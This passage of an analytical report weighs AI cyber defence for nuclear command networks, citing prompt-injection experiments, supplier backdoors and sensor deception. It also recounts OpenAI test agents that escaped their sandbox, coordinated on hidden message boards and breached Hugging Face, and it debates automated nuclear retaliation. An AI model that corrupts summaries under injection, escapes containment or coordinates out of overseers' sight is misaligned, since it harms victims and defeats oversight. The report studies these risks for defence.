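| The same, plus filtering out suspicious text | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| The same warning, plus a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Averaged over all four kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the fixed choice of answers. But both averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, which a competent attacker would avoid. The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so some of the differences between defences may be due to chance.

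With no defence, the most successful text corrupted summaries by omitting the attack or softening its description, never by explicitly labelling it harmless. A supervisor who checked only for wrong labels would have missed the problem. The experiment used one older model, which had no power to act on the network. An attacker would have more to gain from corrupting an agent that could isolate machines.

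Leading models resist injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, the injected text had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide this from its user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, so these figures are not the latest.

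Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one exchange with the agent. But an attacker may get many attempts. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within about 140 attempts. A defender who watched for failed attempts, as David C recommends, might well notice the attack before then.

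The success rate of an attack depends heavily on the model. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks that injected text into technical compliance documents succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and 84% to 90% against three small models that anyone can download. An isolated network needs a model that runs on its own hardware, which may rule out the most robust ones. But the three small models are at least two years old, and newer ones may be more robust.

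Training a model for security work does not necessarily make it safer. *CT0* (2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that requested more of the attacker's chosen actions than the general model used for comparison. A separate guard program recognised only 25 of 95 injections. It blocked none of 28 harmless inputs, but with so few tested, it could still block up to about 10% of harmless inputs in general, which would make it unusable on a busy network.

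*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested a detector with better results. On one model, the detector reduced the success rate of the strongest injection from 55% to 12%. With a defence that gave the model extra instructions instead, the rate was 57%. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models write better injections, partly because they word them in ways that do not arouse suspicion.

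David C assumes that some prompt injections will succeed, so he recommends using ordinary software to limit what a language model can do. He cites with approval the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. The rule is sensible for an email assistant but very restrictive for a defence agent, which has to read what intruders write. Applied strictly, it would stop a language model that reads the logs from isolating anything. Engineers could let the model explain incidents to staff while a simpler program, which reads only numerical measurements, controls the connections.

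### Routes into a closed nuclear network

A closed network removes some of the advantages attackers have in these tests. Pandey and Bhujang assumed the attacker could send traffic to a service on the public internet, and NC3 should have no such service. Many of its messages probably have a fixed format with little room for free text, which makes injection harder. An outsider also cannot send trial inputs to the detector and see how it responds.

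The argument that outsiders cannot see inside an intrusion detector is much weaker for states, the attackers that matter most here. A state might steal a copy of the model from a supplier or recruit someone who works on it.

An attacker could also compromise a model through its supplier or its updates. A government that installs a language model on a classified network will probably start from one that a company trained on public text, so the model could contain a backdoor before it arrives. Checking the fingerprints of updates would detect changes made in transit, but not a backdoor that was already there. To activate the backdoor, the attacker would also need its trigger to reach the model, which is difficult on a closed network unless the trigger is something that will appear there anyway.

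An intruder can still use logs as a route if they are already inside NC3 or have reached a less protected system that sends data to it. Sensors are the hardest input to close off because a warning system has to observe the outside world. A rival can influence what a satellite or radar detects without breaking into any computer. If AI interpreted those readings, the rival might try to disguise a real launch or make a harmless event look like one.

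Physical conditions make such deception harder. An altered object has to mislead the system from different distances and angles and in different light, although researchers have managed this with road signs. A rival would have few chances to test an attack on a warning satellite and would rarely learn whether the test had worked. Older warning software can also be misled, as happened in 1983 when Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missiles.

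### AI compared with what it would replace

Ordinary software and people also make mistakes, so a fair test compares AI with whatever does the job now. The military testers whose reports GAO reviewed found serious weaknesses that AI did not cause in nearly every weapon they tested. But engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software once they find it, then check that the fix works. Retraining a model to resist one crafted input gives much less assurance that it will resist the next one.

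Conventional detection may be more robust than AI against known attacks. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's examples, the log contained an unmistakable sign of a common attack, but the model described it as routine traffic. Software that searched for that sign would probably have raised an alarm whatever else the log contained. Such a search misses new attacks, so AI is still worth using alongside existing detectors, but not in place of them. An attacker who fooled the AI would then still have to get past the other detectors.

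Without a model to check the logs, often nobody does. Testers left traces in the logs of several American weapons, and no one read them. Even a model that an attacker could fool a third of the time would have been an improvement, provided that staff did not treat a lack of alerts as proof that there was no attack. A summary that omits an attack could be worse than no summary if it makes people stop searching.

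The comparison with people is harder, because almost none of these experiments tried the same deception on human analysts. The five people who outperformed the software agents in Nyberg and colleagues' test did not face an attacker trying to mislead them specifically. Attackers often deceive people too, and people get tired and ignore alarms. But an attacker who steals a model can practise on it thousands of times, and a trick that works may then work on every machine that runs the same model. An attacker cannot practise on an exact copy of a duty officer, and a trick that fools one officer may not fool the next.

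The case for AI is therefore strongest where the present arrangement is weak and people can correct a mistake, as with logs that no one currently reads. It is much weaker where existing checks work well and a single error could be catastrophic, because AI has less to add there and the weaknesses it introduces could do the most harm.

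## AI defence in working networks and nuclear organisations

In laboratory tests, AI helps most where nobody reads the logs. American commanders have told Congress they want AI to help defend their nuclear networks, and one has said his command already uses machine learning for this. None of them has published results. Most evidence from working networks therefore comes from ordinary companies, and much of it comes from firms that sell the software.

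### American plans, trials and uses

Human teams already provide cyber defence for American nuclear forces. The Watch's *U.S. cyber forces enhance security of nation's nuclear triad* describes a team of military cyber specialists who went to Guam to defend Navy communications that support Strategic Command's nuclear mission. AI would assist teams like this one or take over some of their tasks.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command was leading the effort to detect and respond to intrusions into NC3. He called for the "tailored incorporation" of AI, a plan meant to give defenders a better picture of the network and a faster response. He also said that the command needed data scientists who knew AI and could work at several levels of secrecy, so it probably did not yet have enough of them.

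Cotton described the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, a trial that Congress had ordered. It is meant to provide a common approach to cybersecurity across NC3 that works on different hardware and adapts to each site. Cotton did not say that the pilot used AI. It could still make AI easier to introduce later if it collects consistent data from old and varied equipment, because a detector needs data from a machine to learn what is normal on it.

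The nearest thing to a public statement of use came a year later, when General Stephen Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, told the Senate that Air Force Global Strike Command was using machine learning "to sense, monitor, and defend against intrusions". The command runs the bombers and land-based missiles. Davis said a human would always be in control, but he did not name the systems the software protects or explain whether it can isolate a machine or only alert someone. He also described the command as still "transforming" into one that relies on data, so the use may be at an early stage.

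Davis's statement gives some support to the argument that there are too few human defenders. Staffing in ten "critical" nuclear career fields averaged 80%, partly because Congress had funded new posts, but he did not say whether network defence was one of those fields.

Other officers have described ideas that are not yet plans. At a 2025 symposium, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force said that trends in cybersecurity data could be useful to decision makers, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). At the same event, Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command suggested that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He argued that a human operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised.

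Neuman's idea would bring AI much closer to a launch than log analysis does. Every order would depend on the software's choice of route, although the software would not decide whether to use a weapon. An attacker who could make healthy links look compromised might steer an order onto a link they controlled, or leave the software with no route it classed as safe. Sending the order by every route at once would avoid much of this danger. Neuman also said that people must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and that their job is to make sure the data is right. Checking the data will be difficult if, as he says, they cannot tell which routes are safe.

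The work seems to have continued without being a high priority. In June 2026 the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) told the website War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. They gave NC3 cybersecurity as one area where progress had not stopped. This is informed outside opinion and does not establish whether any particular system is being tested or used.

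Strategic Command's more recent statements are broader. In August 2026 its new head, Admiral Richard Correll, said that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems as it modernised NC3, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He did not mention cyber defence in that passage. The command is also setting up an alliance with companies and universities to develop NC3 technology, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. Either plan could bring in AI defenders, but neither commits the command to using them.

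### Britain, France, Russia and China

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, funds a research programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, which the engineering company Frazer-Nash manages. Its researchers develop software that can respond to an attack on a military system and help the system recover without waiting for a person. They have trained agents in simulators and tried some of the ideas on more realistic equipment, so the programme counts as a trial. The ministry has not publicly connected it with Britain's nuclear submarines, although such software would suit submarines on patrol.

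France's defence ministry listed cyber defence among its priorities for AI in 2019 and created an agency for military AI in 2024, but these are general military plans. China reorganised its forces in 2024 and gave a new Information Support Force responsibility for military networks, but it has not said what part AI plays in defending the nuclear ones. Russia has published very little on the subject.

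We can infer almost nothing from this silence about what these countries do, because a government would have reason to hide its automated defence from attackers whether it was good or poor.

### Speed and accuracy on ordinary networks

Most figures on how much AI speeds up defence come from companies that sell security products. In IBM's 2025 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, those using AI and automation extensively took about 80 days less to find and contain the breach than those using none. IBM sells such tools, although a separate research institute, Ponemon, carried out the survey. More seriously, the two groups probably differed in other ways, because an organisation that can afford extensive automation can usually also afford more analysts and newer equipment.

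In a 2024 paper, Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu used records from working security centres and found that organisations that adopted Microsoft's AI assistant took about 30% less time to resolve an incident. They acknowledged that other differences between adopters and non-adopters might explain some of this. Resolution time also doesn't measure accuracy, since an analyst who trusts a mistaken summary may close a case very quickly.

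A study by the Australian science agency CSIRO was more independent, though it relied on data from a security company, eSentire. Over ten months, 45 of the company's analysts put 3,090 questions to a language model. They mostly asked for help understanding technical material, such as an unfamiliar command, and asked for an outright verdict in only about 4% of the questions. They used the model as a reference tool and made the judgements themselves. The study did not measure whether they caught more intruders.

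No independent study appears to have compared similar working networks with and without AI defence. Such a study would be hard to run even in business, because few companies would agree to leave half their machines less protected. The best evidence that AI speeds up detection therefore comes from tests in which researchers controlled the attack, such as Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range test.

None of these figures transfers easily to NC3. Most come from offices with internet connections, commercial software and a steady supply of attacks to learn from. Speed is also the main benefit they measure, but a nuclear command would need to know how often the software interrupted a legitimate message.

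### Programmes that give leading models to defenders

AI companies have started giving defenders early or special access to their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected technology companies and maintainers of widely used software search their code for flaws with Mythos Preview before any general release of the model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on vetted security workers than on ordinary users. The companies hope defenders will find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

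Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could not check most of these at the time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Earlier in 2026, Mozilla confirmed 22 flaws that an older Anthropic model had found in its Firefox browser in two weeks, and rated 14 of them as highly severe. This is better evidence, because Mozilla's own engineers had to make the repairs and so had good reason to reject false reports.

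Results were more mixed for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's payments for reported flaws in January 2026 after it received a large number of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Months earlier, he had praised other AI-assisted reports that led to dozens of fixes. The value of such reports seems to depend largely on whether a skilled person checks the AI's findings before submitting them.

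Nuclear organisations would probably benefit from AI defence indirectly at first. Their business networks run commercial software such as SharePoint, so they gain when the supplier finds a flaw before an intruder does. But to check code written specially for NC3 with AI, a government would have to run the model on a classified network or let a private company see some of its most sensitive software.

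### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American company that was one of Project Glasswing's partners, caused one of the largest computer failures on record with its defensive software. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update meant to help the software detect new attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of those in use. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospital networks they examined.

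The update supplied 21 pieces of information to installed software designed for 20, which made the software read memory it should not have touched. The software needed deep access to the operating system to detect and stop malware, so its failure crashed the whole machine. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's checking program missed the error because it had a fault of its own. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

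This was a failure of ordinary software, not a bad decision by an AI system. It is relevant because an autonomous defence agent would need similar access and might also receive frequent updates. It is also a real example of the shared failure that could disable two NC3 relays at once if both run the same defensive software.

An isolated nuclear network would have had some protection from this accident, because staff carry updates in by hand and might well have heard about the crashes before installing anything. But software written for a single classified network has no other customers to discover its faults first. Its operators could update one site at a time and keep a different product on the backup, though this would leave some machines exposed to a new attack for longer. After the outage, CrowdStrike also began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when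 to install them.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to solve cybersecurity exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August, which shows that the trouble had begun two months earlier:

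- In May, agents started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the server, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had gained an administrator's control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the routes they had found.
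- The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents found another way out over the following days and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into one other outside service. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and most of the activity came from the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two as comparable in scale.

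Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's defenders had reacted before OpenAI, which operated the agents, understood what was happening.

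OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but they had to confine their analysis to 7–13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The most independent account therefore omits the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, for which OpenAI is the main source. OpenAI's account of those alerts is more believable because it is unflattering to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

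According to Fortune, the outside researchers' report focuses on how the agents used an improvised message board to carry out the attack together. Neither company describes the agents as malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the article describes the agents as looking for answers to the test. OpenAI calls their actions a by-product of trying to solve the exercises. The agents still seriously damaged someone else's security to complete their task.

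In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

### What this means for an agent that pursues intruders

The developers had asked these agents to attack, not defend, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, which is plausible but is the company's own judgement after the event. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often a defence agent would exceed its limits, because the behaviour of attacking agents is a poor guide to that of defending ones.

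Still, a defence agent would need many of the same abilities. It would have to keep working when its first approach fails, notice weaknesses and share information with other agents. It might also need some of the same exemptions, because safeguards can misclassify examining malware or testing a network for flaws as an attack. A developer who removes those safeguards for this reason is in a position close to OpenAI's.

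The clearest danger is that an agent will act outside the network it defends. Suppose an agent has orders to keep an intruder out of a warning network, and the intruder keeps returning from a server abroad. Disabling that server would serve the agent's goal, much as breaking into Hugging Face served the test agents' goal. Written instructions to stay inside the defender's network might not be enough, since the agents at OpenAI also got past technical barriers. A government whose agent disabled a rival's military server could face Ben Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma.

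Physical isolation would make such an escape much harder. OpenAI's sandbox was not fully isolated because the agents needed software packages, and they escaped through the server that supplied them. NC3 also has to receive updates and outside data at some points. Engineers could make those connections one-way, using hardware that the agent cannot reconfigure. This would restrict the agent's access to foreign systems even if it disobeyed instructions, but it would not stop the agent from isolating the wrong machine on its own network.

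Duty officers may learn most from how OpenAI handled the alerts. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and the responders correctly identified the source of the activity, but they let it continue, apparently because a cybersecurity test seemed to explain it. With a defence agent, staff could explain away suspicious activity like this every day, since the agent's normal work includes scanning machines, changing settings and moving files. They would need a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do at each moment, and someone with clear authority to switch it off when its actions did not match that record.

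Cooperation between agents creates a related problem. The NATO design lets defence agents warn and help one another. At OpenAI, agents used a similar ability to share methods and stolen credentials with many others. After staff closed the first message board, agents created another on the same kind of server. Supervisors of a nuclear network would therefore have to monitor the official channel and any other place where agents could leave messages.

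### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a comparison of a nuclear network with and without AI defence, but the American military does test whether launch orders would get through. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction treats NC3 as measurable, with a numerical reliability for its procedures. Hayes lists regular tests, including twice-yearly simulated launches of Minuteman missiles, but the numerical results are secret.

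Hayes also found that the instruction's methods do not cover the reliability of AI or how the system performs during a cyber attack. Strategic Command may have newer methods, but it has not published any. So even if outsiders could see results from the old methods, they could not tell whether an AI defender had made a launch order more or less likely to arrive.

Officials could fill part of the gap by running the software on traffic recorded during exercises and counting how many of the links it would have cut were carrying a legitimate order or warning. Red teams could also attack a replica of the network to see what the software missed, though this would test only the kinds of attack they thought of.

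Years of use would not settle the question either, even for officials with full access, because serious attacks on these networks are probably rare and there are few networks to compare. If a command installed an AI defender and found no intruders for a year, the software might have kept them out or failed to detect them.

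## The argument against delegating nuclear delivery decisions to AI

Some opponents of giving AI the power to launch nuclear weapons base part of their case on its vulnerability to attack. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Attackers can compromise AI systems by feeding them false data, tampering with their training or taking over the computers they run on.
2. Operators may not notice the compromise before the system acts.
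3. If an AI system has authority to launch, false data or a corrupted model can cause a launch that no one intended.
4. Nobody can undo the harm.
5. Governments must therefore not delegate nuclear delivery decisions to AI.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, briefly argues that AI would have to be extremely resistant to manipulation of its input data before anyone could trust it with nuclear decisions, and that developers have found this very hard to achieve.

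The four premises alone do not establish the conclusion. Even if all of them are true, delegation could still be safer if people were even easier to fool than AI, or if they often failed to act when they should. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that people would order fewer wrongful launches than AI would, without failing to carry out so many rightful ones that the benefit is lost. Most of the serious objections concern this comparison.

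### How well the premises hold up

Tests of evasion, poisoning and instruction injection leave little doubt that attackers can compromise AI. But attackers can compromise almost any computer, so the risk depends on how likely they are to succeed against a launch system. Lindsay's account of how hard it is to control NC3 covertly suggests that few states could do it by breaking in. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a method that might not require a break-in. A third party could send fake signals or images of an incoming missile attack as a diversion. A launch system has to read its sensors, so its designers could not prevent this simply by cutting off the input.

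Unnoticed compromise is a bigger problem for a launch system than for most AI. Hruby and Miller write that poisoning is often hard to detect until the model makes a mistake. A bank can retrain a fraud detector that starts making mistakes, but a launch system's first visible mistake might be a launch. Exercises would provide some evidence of whether the system was compromised, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor activated only by a particular trigger. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes more generally that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against a known truth. For a warning of attack, that test may not be possible until the warheads either land or fail to arrive.

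It is hard to dispute that launching a ballistic missile is irreversible, though commanders can recall bombers. Lin notes that an AI launch system would be less risky if people could disable a missile launched by accident, but he doesn't recommend building one. An attacker might use the disabling mechanism to stop missiles launched on a valid order. A decision not to launch is easier to correct. A government that wrongly dismisses a warning can still retaliate later if some of its weapons and a way to command them survive. This is a reasonable expectation for a country with missile submarines at sea, but less so for one that could lose its whole arsenal in the first minutes.

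### Ordering, relaying and steering

Whether a compromised system can cause a launch depends on its task. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines automated nuclear use as a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. A convincing false input is enough to make such a system launch. The argument against delegation applies in full here, where AI orders the launch.

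Lin writes that in every known arrangement, national leaders make the decision and a chain of people relays it to the forces. Software could take over the relaying, as in General Neuman's idea of letting AI choose the route. If each order included a code that the software could not produce, and crews checked that code before launching, an attacker who controlled the software could delay or lose an order but could not invent one. This would mainly threaten the "always" half of the always/never requirement. If AI also replaced the crews who check the code, the attacker might not need a valid code to cause a launch.

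According to AI Frontiers, boost-glide weapons, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre towards the target, already use AI-enabled technology to adjust their course. Corrupted guidance could send a warhead to the wrong city or country, although it could not start a war by itself, because the weapon flies only after someone has ordered its launch.

Using a vehicle that patrols and identifies its own target delegates much more to AI, because the vehicle makes a nuclear delivery decision after people have released it. Hruby and Miller found that existing technology struggled to identify objects reliably, navigate without satellite positioning and withstand cyber attack. They recommended a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. A radio link for recalling the vehicle would help people correct mistakes, but an attacker could jam the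 link or try to use it.

### What an independent check is worth

A human check protects better against a compromised system when the person has evidence from outside that system. As an invented example, suppose a country's warning system has a 1% chance each year of producing a false signal that would lead to a launch if nobody stopped it. If a person with separate evidence, such as a direct line to a different set of sensors, stops 99% of false signals, the yearly chance of a false launch is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If the person sees only the compromised system's output and stops half of the false signals, the chance is 1% × 50%, or 1 in 200. Small yearly risks add up over the decades that nuclear systems stay in service.

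| Check on the false signal | Chance of a false launch in a year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Person who sees only the compromised output | 1 in 200 | 22% |
| Person with independent evidence | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

The protection comes from the independence of the check rather than the presence of a person. The last two rows both have a human in the loop, but their risks differ by a factor of 50. A second computer with its own sensors would also bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000 if it stopped 99% of false signals.

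Attackers make independence harder to achieve because they can also attack the check. If they corrupted the person's separate evidence in one case out of ten, and the person stopped only half of the false signals in those cases, the yearly chance would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Most of the remaining risk would come from those cases. Spending money to keep the two sources apart might therefore do more good than spending it to make either one slightly more accurate.

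In practice, warning channels can look more independent than they are. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, the early-warning system sends leaders an automatic alert, while a duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alert is a mistake. Having two channels protects against an attacker who tampers with messages on one of them, but it protects much less against false sensor data if the operator and the software use the same data.

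Lin argues that an AI system in charge of combining all warning data would almost certainly have treated the false alarm of November 1979 as a real attack. The alarm came from a training scenario, and a realistic scenario contains everything the sensors would report, so someone had to look beyond that data. Lin is probably right about software that received only the scenario. But officers ended the alert by checking the sensors directly, and software with the same access could have done the same. People have a clearer advantage when the useful evidence is something nobody thought to give the machine, such as the political situation that day.

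### Attackers can deceive people too

Defenders of automation can reply that human chains of command are also open to attack. Shanahan expects adversaries to fake audio or video statements by political or military leaders in a crisis. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. Having many people in the chain may also offer less protection than it seems to, because they check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. A forged order that passed every check might therefore reach the missiles.

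This is a good objection to the idea that a human presence is enough, but a poor reason to replace people with AI, because people would still have to choose the AI system's instructions, update it and decide when to switch it on. An attacker could deceive those people, and the AI system would add its own weaknesses to theirs.

The objection does suggest a better use of people, who add more protection where they can still ask questions and draw on separate information. A crew that must carry out any order with a valid code acts much like a machine, and adding more such crews would not help against a forged order.

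### The case for an American "dead hand"

Keeping people in charge of the decision doesn't help if a cyber attack stops their order from reaching the forces. An enemy who expected to cut the president off from the forces might be tempted to strike first, and automatic retaliation could remove that temptation. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States consider an automatic retaliation system.

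They were more concerned about speed than about hacking. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but they quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes. They also expected an attack to damage the command network through physical destruction, electromagnetic pulse or cyber attack.

Lowther and McGiffin listed four options for the United States. It could build forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate. It could invest in intelligence about enemy preparations and strike first. It could place weapons near its rivals, so that they would be equally short of time and more willing to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and said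 their primary concern was not which option the country chose.

The proposal quickly drew attention. Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described it as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) replied in *War on the Rocks*, which had published the original article, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

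Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin described their proposal in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons and authorise the chosen response that best fit the attack. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary.

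They present this as a design that avoids giving AI decision-making authority. The president would choose the responses, but in the form "if this attack happens, do that", and the software would decide whether the attack had happened. A cyber attacker would try to falsify that judgement, so the argument against delegation still applies. If the switch to automatic mode were announced, any third party would also know when a fake attack could have the greatest effect.

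Lowther and McGiffin propose two safeguards. Several algorithms of different designs would each assess the data, and the system would pass on a result only if they all agreed; otherwise a person would step in. The country would also keep using two kinds of sensor, with satellites detecting the heat of a launch and radars confirming it. The algorithms would be less independent than the sensors, because an attacker who corrupted the data before it reached them could make them all report the same false attack. An enemy who wanted to block retaliation would need to fool only one algorithm, since any disagreement would return the decision to a president with a few minutes left.

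Automatic retaliation would make war less likely only if it added less risk of a false launch than the risk of attack it removed. Suppose it eliminated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a real nuclear strike but introduced a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a false launch. The overall danger would be ten times higher than before. Using automatic mode only in a crisis would reduce the number of days at risk, but attackers would be most active on those days.

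Governments can also protect a valid order without automating the decision. Hruby and Miller think AI that keeps communications working under attack, for example by finding new routes, would probably be stabilising, but consider automated retaliation highly risky and best avoided. Leaders can authorise other people to act if the leaders die. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. This risks unauthorised use, but a person who can doubt the machines' output still makes the final judgement.

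### Perimeter and the person in the bunker

The best-known precedent is Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, which the Soviet Union deployed late in the Cold War. It worked in stages, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. After someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found signs of one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, on the assumption the leaders were dead.

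IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduces further details from a 2009 *Wired* article. If the link to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter would shut down. If the link had failed, authority would pass to whoever was on duty, who could have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. That person would decide whether to press the button.

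On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the decision to launch. Other descriptions are less clear about whether a person makes that decision. In their second article, Lowther and McGiffin go from lost contact to the launch of special missiles that send authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, without mentioning anyone in between. Hruby and Miller write only that it is "widely believed" that a person has to authorise a launch.

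Much of what English-language writers say about Perimeter comes from the *Wired* article. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) still called the system "alleged". Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has since said that Russia has modernised it, according to an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. It is not publicly known whether the modern version still needs a person.

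Perimeter may have been meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes *Wired*'s sources as saying so. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait to see whether a warning was true.

This reasoning favours a system that waits for nuclear explosions over one that acts on warning of an attack. To trigger Perimeter falsely, an attacker would have had to wait until officials switched it on, imitate the physical effects of a nuclear explosion and cut the link to the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could respond to incoming weapons before anything had exploded, so false warning data might be enough to trigger it.

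The human check in Perimeter was probably weaker than it sounds. An officer deep underground, cut off from the leadership, might have known only what the system reported. Such an officer would be closer to the person in the invented example who stops half of the false signals than to the one who stops 99%. Cutting communications is also one of the more plausible aims of a cyber attack, and a system that treats silence as evidence that the leaders are dead makes such an attack more dangerous.

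Governments may still find automatic retaliation attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it can make a nuclear threat more believable, because a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences. A leader who hands over control gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. They do not recommend automatic retaliation, but they warn that states may have an incentive to adopt it. Vulnerability to hacking makes the tactic less attractive, because an attacker might be able to take control of the system.

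### If AI became more secure than people

The cyber argument would weaken if AI became harder to deceive than the people it replaced. Because the argument depends on facts about technology, by itself it supports a ban on delegation until the technology is secure better than it supports a permanent ban. Hruby and Miller's ban on fully autonomous weapons is similarly conditional.

Proving that an AI system was secure enough would be very difficult. To show with 95% confidence that its yearly chance of a false launch was below 1 in 10,000, testers would need the equivalent of about 30,000 years of realistic operation without a failure. Simulations can run faster than real time, but they include only the attacks testers thought of. Nobody has shown that human control is that safe either. Roughly 80 years without a wrongful launch are consistent with a yearly risk of nearly 4%, so the historical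 record alone can't show whether human or AI control would be safer.

Even a very secure AI system would not have to replace people. If it stopped 99% of false signals and an independent person stopped 99% of the rest, the yearly chance of a false launch in the example would fall to 1 in a million. But if the AI system had a veto, an attacker would have another way to block a valid order. A warning that people could overrule would avoid this, but would protect less against false launches.

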